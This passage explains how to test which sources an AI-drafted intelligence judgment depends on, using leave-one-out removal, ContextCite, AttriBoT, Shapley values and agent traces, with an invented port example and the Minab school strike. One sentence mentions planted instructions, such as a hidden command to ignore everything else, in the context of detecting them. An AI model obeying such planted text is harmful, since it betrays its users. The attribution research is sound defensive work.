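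score = (preference after the swap − preference with the irrelevant document) / (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

A score of 1 means that the swapped part fully restored the tendency to cite, and 0 means that it made no difference.

The model's decision to cite depended heavily on matching names. If the question and the document both mentioned Uganda, the model marked the name early on, and that mark later influenced the citation. Activations at the answer itself were not among the strongest influences, though the researchers had expected them to be central. Amplifying the parts of the model involved in citing by 20 percent produced more than 90 percent of the missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were right.

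van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering. This is evidence from one small model and very simple questions, and matching names is often a reasonable sign that a document is relevant. But it explains how a model could answer from memory and still cite the right document.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) estimated how often models answer from memory when they have been given documents. They took a value that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, usually a date, changed it throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original value must have drawn it from memory. This happened for 1.2 percent of the claims they could test in the smallest of six open models and 15.7 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2 percent to 13.3 percent from the smallest model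 to the largest.

These rates depend on the size of the change. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6 percent when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 16.3 percent when they moved them by more than a century, presumably because the model was more likely to reject an absurd date. All six models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

The four models that cited regularly attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of the remembered claims, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages. Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic support checks did no better than chance at distinguishing the two kinds of claim. In the port example, a model could therefore cite the port official's report beside the 30-day estimate and score 100 percent on both citation recall and citation precision, even if it would have given the same estimate without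 the report.

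## How does removing a source show what an answer depends on?

A *source removal test* checks whether a model needed the port official's report for its 30-day estimate by removing the report from the model's context and asking the same question again. Nothing else changes, so if the estimate changes by more than chance would explain, the missing report caused the difference.

The test applies the question from Heuer's sensitivity step to a model. Unlike an analyst who has already read S1's report, a model that starts a new session without it has no knowledge of its contents, unless the same facts were in its training data.

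### The steps of the test

1. Write down the question, and write the judgment as a sentence that an answer either states or doesn't. "The port will reopen within 30 days" works. "The outlook for the port is improving" is too vague.
2. Give the model the question and all the sources, and collect several answers, each in a new session.
3. Withhold one source and collect the same number of answers. Keep the model version, the instructions, the settings and the order of the other documents the same.
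4. Mark each answer for whether it states the judgment.
5. Compare the share of answers that state it with and without the source.
6. Put the source back and repeat the test for the next one. Withholding one source at a time is called *leave-one-out*.

Comparing one answer given with the source to one given without it is not enough to show whether the answer depends on that source, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Turning off the random element in the software doesn't fully solve this. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that the output of models on a provider's servers still varies, because rounding errors depend on how the servers group requests.

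The tester also has to stop the system from searching again during the test. Otherwise, the system may find another document with the same fact, and the removed source will seem not to matter.

Marking the answers takes some care. "Three to four weeks" states the judgment about the port and "about five weeks" doesn't, but whether "early next month" does depends on today's date. People can mark a hundred answers by hand, ideally without knowing which sources the model had. For larger numbers, another language model can do it. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to decide whether answers matched, and the model's decisions agreed strongly with those of two human annotators. Most of the questions had short factual answers, though, which are easier to match than forecasts.

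Zhou and colleagues needed thousands of these tests to train models, so they used only five answers per test, one with the source present and four without it. They called the source influential if the first answer agreed with it and at most one of the other four did. They called it non-influential if the first answer did not agree with it, or if at least three of the other four did. They left the remaining cases unscored.

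Four answers are a small sample for a single important judgment. Suppose a model agrees with a source when it is given the source, and gives the same answer a quarter of the time without it. The rule would label that source influential about 74 percent of the time, leave it unscored 21 percent and call it non-influential 5 percent. Such errors matter more to a commander relying on one report than they do across thousands of training examples.

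The rule also works only for sources that point to a particular answer. The port imagery (S2) gives no reopening date, so it has no answer to match. The six steps above avoid this problem by checking for the judgment itself.

### Two ways to measure the effect

The simplest measure is the change in how often the judgment appears. For a question *q*, a set of documents *D*, a document *d* and a judgment *J*:

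effect of *d* = P(*J* | *q*, *D*) − P(*J* | *q*, *D* without *d*)

An effect of 0 means removing the document made no difference, and an effect of 1 means the judgment always appeared with the document and never without it. A negative effect means the document made the judgment less likely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines the same quantity for individual claims and points out that it captures the total effect of removal, including any change in how the model reads the remaining documents.

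The other measure keeps the original answer and calculates how much less likely the model would be to write it without the document. If *R* is the original answer, word for word, then:

fall for *d* = log P(*R* | *q*, *D*) − log P(*R* | *q*, *D* without *d*)

Software feeds the original answer back to the model and records the probability the model assigns to each token, so the model doesn't generate a new answer. The formula uses logarithms because the probability of any long answer is tiny. If the model gives a short answer a probability of 0.08 with a document and 0.002 without it, removing the document makes the answer 40 times less likely, and the natural log of its probability falls by about 3.7.

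Only the second measure needs access to the model's probabilities. An agency that runs an open model on its own computers has that access, but someone using a commercial chatbot may see only the text of the answers. The first measure works with any system that lets the tester choose the documents and repeat the question.

The second measure takes less computation because it needs one calculation for each source instead of many new answers. But the probability of the original sentence depends on its wording, so it can fall sharply even if removing S1 changes only how the model phrases the same judgment. The change in how often the judgment appears is more useful to a decision maker.

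Either measure can find a source that a citation check would miss. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *corroborative* attribution, which looks for sources that support a statement, from *contributive* attribution, which looks for sources that caused the model to make it. These correspond to support and dependence. If a model misreads a line in a ship's manifest and reports nuclear components, no source supports the claim, so a corroborative method may find nothing, but a contributive method should point to the misread line, which an investigator would want to see first.

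Cohen-Wang and colleagues also test single sentences of a long answer by holding the text before the sentence fixed and measuring how removing a source changes the sentence's probability. An analyst could use this to test one key judgment in a ten-page draft, but the earlier text can hide the judgment's dependence on a source. If the draft has already said that repairs will finish in 28 days, the model can infer the reopening date from that statement, and removing S1 will barely change the date's probability, even if the 28-day figure came from S1.

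### The port example

Suppose an agency runs the test on an AI-drafted judgment that the port will reopen within 30 days. S1 is the port official with access to the repair schedule, S2 is the satellite imagery, and S3 and S4 are the press reports. The agency collects 20 answers with each set of sources and gets these invented results:

| Sources supplied | Answers with the judgment | Share | Effect of removal | Approximate 95 percent range |
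|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | | |
| All but S1 | 5 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.88 |
| All but S2 | 15 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.08 to 0.38 |
| All but S3 | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.19 to 0.19 |
| All but S4 | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.19 to 0.19 |
| None | 2 of 20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.61 to 0.99 |

The full set and the four single removals take 5 × 20 = 100 runs, and the test with no sources adds another 20.

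The ranges come from the standard error, which shows how much an effect would typically vary if the agency repeated the whole test. For S1 it is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 20) ≈ 0.12

The effect of removing S1 is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. S1 is a key source because the system usually doesn't reach the judgment without it.

The result for S2 is less clear. Its effect of 0.15 has the same standard error of 0.12, so the imagery may matter somewhat or not at all. If the shares stayed the same, the agency would need about 50 answers with each set of sources to distinguish that effect from zero. For S3 and S4, 20 answers are also too few to rule out an effect of nearly 0.2 in either direction.

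Without sources, the model has to answer from memory. Here it then reaches the judgment only 10 percent of the time, so the documents account for most of the result.

This run also helps the agency interpret low scores. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that a score near zero can mean either that a document is irrelevant or that the model already knew what it says. In the port example, the model didn't know the date, so prior knowledge can't explain the zeros for S3 and S4. The model may not have used these press reports, or the other sources may have made them unnecessary.

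Here, the sources' individual effects add up to their combined effect of 0.80. The sum can differ from the combined effect in other cases, for example when two sources repeat each other.

With these results, the source summary statement should contain a sentence like this:

> The judgment that the port will reopen within 30 days depends mainly on S1. The system reached that judgment in 18 of 20 runs with all four sources, but in only 5 of 20 without S1. Removing S2, S3 or S4 made no difference that we could distinguish from chance.

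A commander who reads this knows which source to question first. The agency should also read the 15 answers that didn't contain the judgment, because they show what would be left of the assessment without S1. If most of them predict a reopening but give no date, the agency can add that to the statement. The commander has even more need to know if most of them predict a three-month closure.

### Faster methods for many sources

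Four sources are easy to test one by one, but a research system may work from hundreds of passages, and generating 20 answers for each removal would soon require a lot of computation. Researchers have developed several methods that require less, all of which measure changes in the probability of the original answer.

*ContextCite*, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, removes many sources at once. It splits the documents into sentences, keeps or drops each sentence at random, and records how likely the original answer is with the sentences that remain. After a few dozen rounds, it fits a simple equation to the results:

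log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability of the original answer, and *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if it wasn't. The weight *wᵢ* is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, sets most weights to zero and keeps only those with strong support in the data. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it means the method can use fewer rounds than there are sentences. In one example, 32 rounds were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

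Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small open models on up to 1,000 examples from each of two question collections and one collection of news summaries. With 32 rounds, it matched or beat every alternative they tried, including one that uses the model's *attention weights*, the internal numbers that set how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. It also ranked planted instructions, such as a hidden command to ignore everything else, as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time, which would be useful to an agency worried about planted documents. But the equation assumes that the effects of sentences add up, so it can be wrong when two sentences matter only in combination.

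Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, kept the leave-one-out test and made it faster. An exact test needs one calculation with the full context and another for each source removed. Each of these processes almost the whole context again, so doubling the number of sources roughly quadruples the work. AttriBoT reduces it in three ways:

- It stores the model's calculations for the text before the removed source and reuses them. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it made the test about 1.6 times as fast.
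- It removes whole paragraphs first, and then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. The effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of its sentences.
- It lets a smaller model from the same family score the large model's answer. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with the large model's own, and those from a 1-billion-parameter model at 0.88.

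Together these methods can make the test more than 300 times as fast, and about 30 times faster than writing the answer. At that speed, a system could test every answer it gives. The small model is probably the weakest part of the test. Abbas and colleagues found that within one family the largest model answered from memory far more often than the smallest. A small model may therefore need a document that the large one could do without, and the test would overstate the large model's dependence on that document.

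Trinh and colleagues tested whether the passages that both methods ranked highest were the ones the model needed to answer correctly. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ContextCite's top passage recovered 38 percent of the accuracy that the full context had added, and AttriBoT's recovered 25 percent. Removing the top passage eliminated 38 percent of the added accuracy with either method. Some questions may need several passages, which would lower these figures, but the results suggest that a good score on the probability of a wording does not guarantee that a method finds the evidence behind an answer.

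Neither method comes with a proof of how far off its scores can be. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) provides such a proof for a different method, which gradually weakens the model's attention to each source instead of removing the source outright. One standard calculation shows, for all sources at once, how fast the probability of the answer starts to change as attention to each source weakens. That initial rate can mislead, because the effect may speed up or level off as attention weakens further. The method therefore adjusts attention to all the sources together in random combinations to estimate the later changes, and tests the few most uncertain sources exactly.

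To bring every estimate within an error of about ε, with a probability of 99 percent, the method needs a number of model evaluations that grows in proportion to

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

The number of sources doesn't appear in this formula, so for a given acceptable error, a context of 10,000 passages needs no more evaluations than one of 1,000. But reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many evaluations. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method using the same kind of evaluation can do better by more than a constant factor.

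The guarantee holds only if the model is *stable*, which roughly means that the later changes shrink quickly enough for a few terms to describe them. Liaw and colleagues found results consistent with this in a 1-billion-parameter model that answered one question from 12 short passages. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that testing all 12 passages exactly might have been faster. The mathematics is strong, but it is not yet known how well the method works on a large model with a long context.

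For a context of 100 passages, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Access needed | Work for 100 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | The text of the answers | 2,020 answers, at 20 for each set of sources |
| Exact leave-one-out | Probabilities | 101 calculations |
| ContextCite | Probabilities | 32 to 256 calculations in the published tests |
| AttriBoT | Probabilities, often from a smaller related model | Up to 300 times less than exact leave-one-out |
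| Sketching | The model's full internal calculations | Set by the accuracy required |

An agency could combine these methods by using a fast one to find the five or ten passages that seem to matter, and then collecting repeated answers for those passages only.

### Agents that search in many steps

So far the model has received all its documents at once. An agent instead decides what to look for next based on what it has already read. Suppose an agent reads S1's report at step 4 and notes that repairs will finish by the end of the month. At step 20 it drafts the 30-day judgment from its notes. If a tester deletes only the report from the context at step 20, the note remains and the judgment stays the same. The tester would wrongly conclude that S1 didn't matter.

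An early document can also change every later search. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search returned a passage that identified the governor as Linda Lingle but did not give her party. The agent then searched for her name and found the answer. Without the first passage, it would not have known whose party to look up.

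To measure such effects, the researchers had a small open model answer 1,000 questions, with at most four searches each. They then deleted each document the model had read, one at a time, and reran everything that came after it. For each rerun, they recorded whether the final answer got worse, whether the next search found less relevant material, and whether the model needed more steps.

Across 23,322 such tests, 35.7 percent of the documents had a positive combined score even though they did not help a model that saw only the document and the question. A document's usefulness on its own was almost uncorrelated with its effect on the search (−0.026). A system that keeps only passages that seem to answer the question may therefore discard some that the agent needs.

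The 35.7 percent figure probably overstates how many documents the agent needed. A single extra step could give a document a positive score, and each deletion was rerun only once. Final answers were on average very slightly better after a deletion, which suggests that many deletions simply led the agent to take different steps. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also acknowledge that only 3.3 percent of the documents helped a model that saw them alone, so nearly any document with a positive score would be counted in the 35.7 percent.

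Shah's work suggests a way to separate the effect of a document from this kind of drift. When an agent is rerun from an early step, any later choice can change, even if nothing has been removed. A fair test should therefore rerun the agent from step 4 several times with S1 and several times without it, then compare the two groups. Comparing the reruns without S1 to the one original run would mix the effect of S1 with chance. Shah has checked the approach only on small artificial examples with known causes, but the reasoning applies to any agent whose choices vary.

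A tester can also check whether a source affected a single decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps the earlier steps fixed, changes what the model sees at one decision, and compares samples of that decision. It does this because rerunning whole tasks takes a lot of resources and later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. In the port example, this method could show whether S1 changed the agent's next search, but not whether it changed the final judgment.

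Leaving the rest of the run's record unchanged takes even less computation. *LOTAPO* (2026), a method for training search models, replaces one search and its results with a deletion marker and recalculates the probability of the correct answer. This takes no new searches, but the later steps stay in place even if the agent would never have taken them without the deleted search.

### Tracing a judgment back through an agent's record

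Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, deal with notes and summaries by working backwards. Their method starts from a statement in the agent's answer and scores earlier messages by how much they influenced it. If one of the most influential messages is the agent's own, the method repeats the scoring for that message, and continues until it reaches something the agent didn't write. When it reaches the result of a search or database lookup, it goes on to the request that produced the result. It follows up to three messages at each stage, for up to eight stages.

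In one example from Tang and colleagues, an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. A single round of scoring points to the message just before, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. *Tokengeist* traces the claim to an earlier note on eligibility, and then to the customer's health reason and an insurance entry in the booking record. The researchers call the single round's failure *provenance collapse*, because the agent's later messages have absorbed the content of the original sources.

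The test covered 3,592 statements from 622 conversations, and four open models did the scoring. When messages were scored by the model's attention weights, a single round found 11 to 38 percent of the original sources, depending on the model and the set of conversations. Repeated tracing found 82 to 94 percent.

*Tokengeist* can also score sources by removing them, using ContextCite instead of attention weights. With ContextCite, it found 76 to 80 percent of the original sources in the longer conversations, compared with 22 to 28 percent in a single round. But each round of scoring took 64 calculations, and tracing one statement took about 70 seconds on average, compared with just over one second with attention weights.

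These figures measure agreement with a reference answer, which language models produced and people partly checked. They don't measure what caused the agent's statement. In the longer conversations, small open models also read the record of a different, closed model. Because *Tokengeist* never reruns the agent, it can show that the 30-day estimate came through a note from S1, but not whether the agent would have found the same date elsewhere.

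A trace can still make the full test practical. Suppose an agent reads 40 documents and takes ten minutes to finish. Running it 20 times with all the documents and 20 times without each one would mean 820 runs, or about 137 hours of computing. If a trace narrows the list to three documents, the same test takes 80 runs and about 13 hours, and many of the runs can happen at the same time. The trace may miss a source, so the tester should add any document that the analysts have reason to doubt.

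## When does source removal give the wrong answer?

In the invented port example, the AI system predicted a reopening within 30 days in 18 of 20 runs when it had all four sources. When the agency withheld both press reports, S3 and S4, the system made that prediction in only 8 of 20 runs. Withholding either report alone left the count at 18, so an analyst who removed sources only one at a time could easily conclude, wrongly, that the press had no influence on the judgment.

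### Duplicated sources

Removing both press reports has an effect of 0.50 (approximate 95 percent range 0.25 to 0.75), so chance is an unlikely explanation. An analyst who compares the two articles finds that S4 is a copy of S3. When only one was removed, the model could still read the same story in the other.

This result also changes what the agency should say about S1, the port official. The system reaches the judgment in 8 of 20 runs with S1 but no press, and in 5 of 20 with the press but no S1. It apparently commits to the date only when it has both the official's report and an article that seems to confirm it. The single removals gave no hint of this. Their effects even added up to the combined effect of all four sources, 0.80, which looked like a sign that nothing was missing but was a coincidence. A corrected source summary statement could read:

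> The judgment that the port will reopen within 30 days depends on S1 and on one press story, which appears in both S3 and S4. The system reached the judgment in 18 of 20 runs with all sources, in 5 of 20 without S1, and in 8 of 20 without the press story.

Withholding several sources at once is called *group removal*. Four sources make only six pairs, so the agency could test them all. A hundred passages make 4,950 pairs, which would take 99,000 answers at 20 per pair, and the test would still miss a story with three copies. It takes less work to look for signs of circular reporting first and then remove each family of related documents together.

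Nobody can tell from the numbers alone that S4 is a copy, so somebody still has to find out where each article came from. If S4's reporter had interviewed a second port official, the agency could have got the same results. The judgment would then be safer than it looks here, because one reporter's mistake would not undermine the other's account.

Sources often overlap even when none has copied another. Trinh and colleagues gave models cybersecurity questions with six passages each and ranked the passages by influence. For Qwen3-32B, the three passages that the best method ranked highest improved accuracy as much as all six did. Removing those three eliminated only 44 percent of the improvement, so the other three could provide more than half of it.

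### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's joint winnings among its members. Applied to sources, it works as if a tester handed the model the documents one at a time in random order, and credited each one with the change it made on arrival. A source's *Shapley value* is its average credit over all possible orders:

Shapley value of *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(earlier sources and *i*) − *v*(earlier sources)]

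Here *v* is the share of answers that state the judgment with a given set of sources.

Suppose a model states a judgment if it has source A, source B or both, but not if it has neither. Whichever source is added first gets a credit of 1, and the other gets 0. Averaged over the two orders, each source has a Shapley value of one half. Leave-one-out gives both 0, because the model still states the judgment when only one source is removed.

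Shapley values have a blind spot of their own, which appears when the model needs both sources:

| Case | Leave-one-out, A and B | Shapley values, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Either source is enough | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| The model needs both | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

A commander would want to know whether either source is enough on its own or the model needs both, because the judgment survives the loss of one source only in the first case. An agency that reports Shapley values should therefore report the removal results beside them.

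Philosophers of causation call the case where either source is enough *overdetermination*. For example, two rocks hit a window at the same moment, and either would have broken it. A simple counterfactual theory, the starting point of David Lewis's 1973 work, defines a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. Neither rock meets that definition, though the rocks plainly broke the window. One reply treats the two rocks together as the cause, which corresponds to group removal. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed another, which lets the tester ask whether the effect would depend on one rock if the other were absent. By that standard, S3 helped cause the judgment, because removing it when S4 is already gone cuts the count from 18 to 8.

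To calculate Shapley values for the port, the agency treats S3 and S4 as one press story and runs every combination of the remaining sources. These invented results extend the earlier ones:

| Sources supplied | Answers with the judgment |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 20 |
| S1 | 6 of 20 |
| S2 | 2 of 20 |
| Press story | 3 of 20 |
| S1 and S2 | 8 of 20 |
| S1 and press story | 15 of 20 |
| S2 and press story | 5 of 20 |
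| All | 18 of 20 |

Three sources can arrive in six orders. S1's credits in those orders average

(0.20 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.60 + 0.65 + 0.65) / 6 ≈ 0.43

The press story gets 0.28 and the imagery (S2) gets 0.08. The three values always add up to the full effect, apart from rounding, which is one reason people like the method.

However, the values depend on how the agency counts its sources. If it treated S3 and S4 as separate, and either article alone had the same effect as both together, the press would get a total of 0.21 instead of 0.28, and S1 would rise to 0.50. Copying an article can therefore make the official look more important. Although Shapley values share credit between duplicates, the agency still needs to find the duplicates before calculating them.

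They also require many answers, since *n* sources make 2ⁿ combinations. At 20 answers per combination, four sources take 320 answers and ten take 20,480. With 30 sources there are more than a billion combinations. A tester can sample random orders instead. For ten sources, 100 orders with one answer at each step take 1,100 answers and give each value a standard error of at most 0.1.

Faster approximations may lose what makes the method useful. Trinh and colleagues tested TokenShapley, which combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar text. The passage it ranked highest recovered, on its own, 46 to 62 percent of the accuracy that the full context had added, depending on the model, but removing that passage lost only 5 to 19 percent.

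### Answers the model already knew

Withholding a document does not remove what the model learned in training. In the earlier example of the container terminal, the system names Company A as the operator with or without the port authority's notice. A removal test therefore gives the notice a score of zero, which could mean either that the system ignores the notice or that it follows the notice when it has one and uses memory only when the notice is missing.

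A tester can distinguish a system that ignores the notice from one that follows it by changing the notice to name Company B. The first will still answer Company A, and the second will answer Company B. Abbas and colleagues did this with dates and other numbers to measure how often six open models answered from memory. They asked each model 800 factual questions, with five retrieved passages per question. They excluded numbers that also appeared in the question, and discarded answers that contained neither value (19 to 24 percent of the records) or contained both without settling on the false one.

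After the researchers changed the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866 in the passages, a model still answered 1037 from memory and cited two of the edited passages. Other answers repeated absurd claims from the passages, such as that the first iPhone was released in 1967.

Abbas and colleagues then asked whether methods that need less computation could identify the claims that came from memory. The last three columns below give the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen memory claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1.

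| Model | Claims from memory (percent) | Support check | Leave-one-out | Probability contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2 | 0.553 | 0.667 | 0.877 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5 | 0.452 | 0.640 | 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3 | 0.505 | 0.557 | 0.802 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 0.526 | 0.541 | 0.779 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3 | 0.506 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 | 0.540 | 0.616 | 0.697 |

Abbas and colleagues argue that the support check fails because a model that answers from memory tends to cite a passage that agrees with it. That seems right for ordinary use, but it explains less about this experiment, in which the edited passages contradicted the claims from memory. A careful checker should have noticed the contradiction, so the scores also reflect the checkers' poor ability to spot a changed date.

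Leave-one-out, which removes one passage at a time, did only slightly better than chance, scoring between 0.541 and 0.667. Removing all the passages at once scored between 0.619 and 0.751. ContextCite, which removes random combinations of sentences, scored 0.507 on the one model the researchers tried it on. They suggest that deletion removes support for every possible answer at once instead of forcing the model to choose between them. If other passages or the model's memory can supply the same answer, its probability hardly falls, whichever source produced it.

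The most successful method compared the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages. Its score averaged about 0.79 when the researchers specified which number to examine. When it searched the whole answer instead, its score on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.760 to 0.668. Fewer than half of the claims it flagged came from memory, even at its best, so an analyst who followed up every flag would mostly be checking sound citations.

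The probability contrast measures what a model can produce from memory, but a model often follows a source instead. Without any passages, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original value for 220 of the claims. When given an edited passage, it followed the passage for 191 of those, or 87 percent. A removal test could therefore mislead an agency that suspects a source of lying. It could show that the model would reach the same judgment from memory, even though the model would probably have repeated the lie if the source had lied. Substitution tests for this by showing what happens when the source is false.

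In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues studied prior knowledge by controlling what the model had learned. They trained three open models on a collection of cybersecurity text and ran four attribution methods on each model before and after this training. They used 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from the training collection and three from a collection they had kept out of training.

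A method that measured only a passage's content should rank the passages the same way before and after the model is trained on their subject. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale that gives most weight to the top-ranked passages and where 1 means identical. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all measure changes in the answer's probability, fell after training. The same relevant passage can therefore look less important because the model has since been trained on its subject.

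The researchers also used the scores to guess which passages came from the training collection. The four methods got about half of them right, and the best reached 52 percent. This part of the study is less convincing because none of the methods was designed for the task, and the researchers had to add a rule for turning scores into guesses. A passage from the training collection may also have influenced the answer through the context, and its label doesn't show whether the influence came from training or from the context.

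If an answer did come from memory, an agency may want to know which training documents the model learned it from. That is even harder to find out, and duplicates complicate it too. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a small model on invented facts and tried to find the documents behind its answers. With one document per fact, a standard method called TRAK found the right document about 90 percent of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10 percent of them. Changes to the calculation improved several methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. However, these methods estimate influence from the model's training calculations, which users of a commercial chatbot can't see.

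For most agencies, the practical remedy is to run the question with no sources, as in the port example, and then to put a false value in each source that matters. Both steps require only the text of the answers.

### Edited documents that no longer look real

Substitution works only if the false value replaces the true one everywhere in the source, including the title. In their first version, Abbas and colleagues edited the passages but left the titles unchanged by mistake. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could then give the year as 2029 in its text. A model that answered 2016 had taken the year from the title, but the protocol recorded the answer as coming from memory. People who checked 97 cases disagreed with the automatic labels on 18, and the titles explained 15 of those disagreements. Correcting the mistake cut the measured rate of answers from memory from 18.7 to 8.2 percent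 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 22.3 to 15.7 percent for the Llama model.

A value from an intelligence report can be missed in more places, such as the subject line, the summary, the file name and later reports that refer to it. Plain removal can also leave information behind in other documents. In the port example, an engineer who reviewed the imagery noted that the repairs were consistent with S1's schedule. If that note stays in the context when S1's report is removed, it still reveals that a schedule exists, and perhaps what is in it.

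A model's answer may also flag the edit as a possible error. When Abbas and colleagues changed the date of the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, the largest Qwen model gave the false date and added that "this could be an error in the provided information". Its answers included a warning like this in 140 cases, about a quarter of its records. The 7-billion-parameter version did this once, and the smaller versions never did. The researchers counted these answers as coming from the passages because they gave the false value. Excluding them would have raised the largest model's rate of answering from memory from 13.3 to 20.0 percent.

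Most of the objections concerned ordinary past years that contradicted what the model had learned. Even when the researchers moved dates by only two to five years, the largest model objected 43 times. Today's leading models are far larger and have learned much more, so they probably detect such edits more often, though the study did not test them. Objecting is good behaviour in an adviser, but it makes the test harder to interpret, because a model that detects a possible error may treat the document differently from one it accepts as accurate.

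Implausible edits also inflate the rate of answers from memory, so testers should keep the false value close to the original. To test whether the system follows S1, a tester should change the figure in S1 from 30 days to 40, not to 300. A realistic alternative, such as a revised schedule that a port official could have seen, is even better.

Deleting two of the four sources may also make a model more cautious just because it has less to read. The agency can check this by replacing the press reports with two articles of similar length on an unrelated subject. If the judgment still appears in about 8 of 20 runs, the drop came from the missing story and not from the shorter context. An agency that edits intelligence reports for a test must also keep the altered copies out of its files, where a retrieval system could later find them.

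### Variation between runs

Twenty runs can miss a real effect. If removing the imagery truly lowered the judgment's frequency from 90 to 75 percent, a test with 20 answers per set of sources would detect this only about one time in four. A standard formula gives the number of answers needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between shares *p* and *r*:

answers per set ≈ 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *r*(1 − *r*)] / (*p* − *r*)²

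For 0.90 and 0.75, the result is about 97. With about 50 answers, an observed difference of 0.15 would be statistically clear, but the agency would have only about an even chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

Testing many sources creates the opposite error. With 100 sources that make no difference, about five will appear to matter at the usual 95 percent standard. The largest measured effect is also probably inflated by chance. The simplest remedy is to use the first round to find candidates, then test those few again with fresh answers.

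Repeating an identical prompt also misses some of the variation. Abbas and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory 5.4 percent of the time with no worked examples in the prompt and 12.6 percent with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference. They had turned off random word choice and did not repeat the experiment with other false values, so their published ranges don't cover that source of variation. An agency can get a more realistic range by varying the wording of the question and the order of the documents, using the same mix of variations with and without the source.

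### Sources the system never retrieved

None of these remedies helps with a report the system never found. A removal test works by taking documents out of the context, so it can only measure the effect of material the system already had.

A failure of this kind preceded the US missile strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, which killed an estimated 120 children. The US military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That tool had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

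The missing link was between two databases, so it would have kept the note from a human planner as well as from a machine. Whether AI contributed to the strike in other ways is disputed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that people familiar with the matter blamed human error. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) relays a September Bloomberg report that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review had listed overreliance on AI among the causes. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

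Suppose a system had used only the target database to judge whether the building was a military site. A removal test could have shown that its answer depended on an old classification and old imagery, but not that an analyst had contradicted them. The result would still have been of some use, because a commander who learns that a judgment depends on a seven-year-old image has a reason to order a new one. But such warnings are easy to override. Three sources told CNN that the military's targeting platform had contained repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

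The remedy for absent sources is to add documents. An agency can have someone search specifically for evidence against the judgment, add what turns up and ask the question again. Some of that evidence may be public. Semafor noted that a fair amount of public information showed a school at the Minab base, and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. The Decoder reports that targeting experts have suggested automatic comparisons with services such as Google Maps.

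Two searches that work in different ways can also give a rough estimate of how much both have missed. If one finds 30 relevant reports, the other finds 20, and 15 appear in both results, then

estimated total = 30 × 20 / 15 = 40

Together the searches found 35 different reports, so about five are probably still missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that every report has some chance of turning up. A note in a disconnected tool can't turn up in either search, so the estimate would leave it out.

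To find a gap like that, an agency has to test the connections. It can put a harmless, clearly labelled test document in each place where analysts record information, and ask the system a question that only that document answers. If an agency had put a test document in the tool that held the 2019 note and searched for the document from the target database, it would have found nothing.

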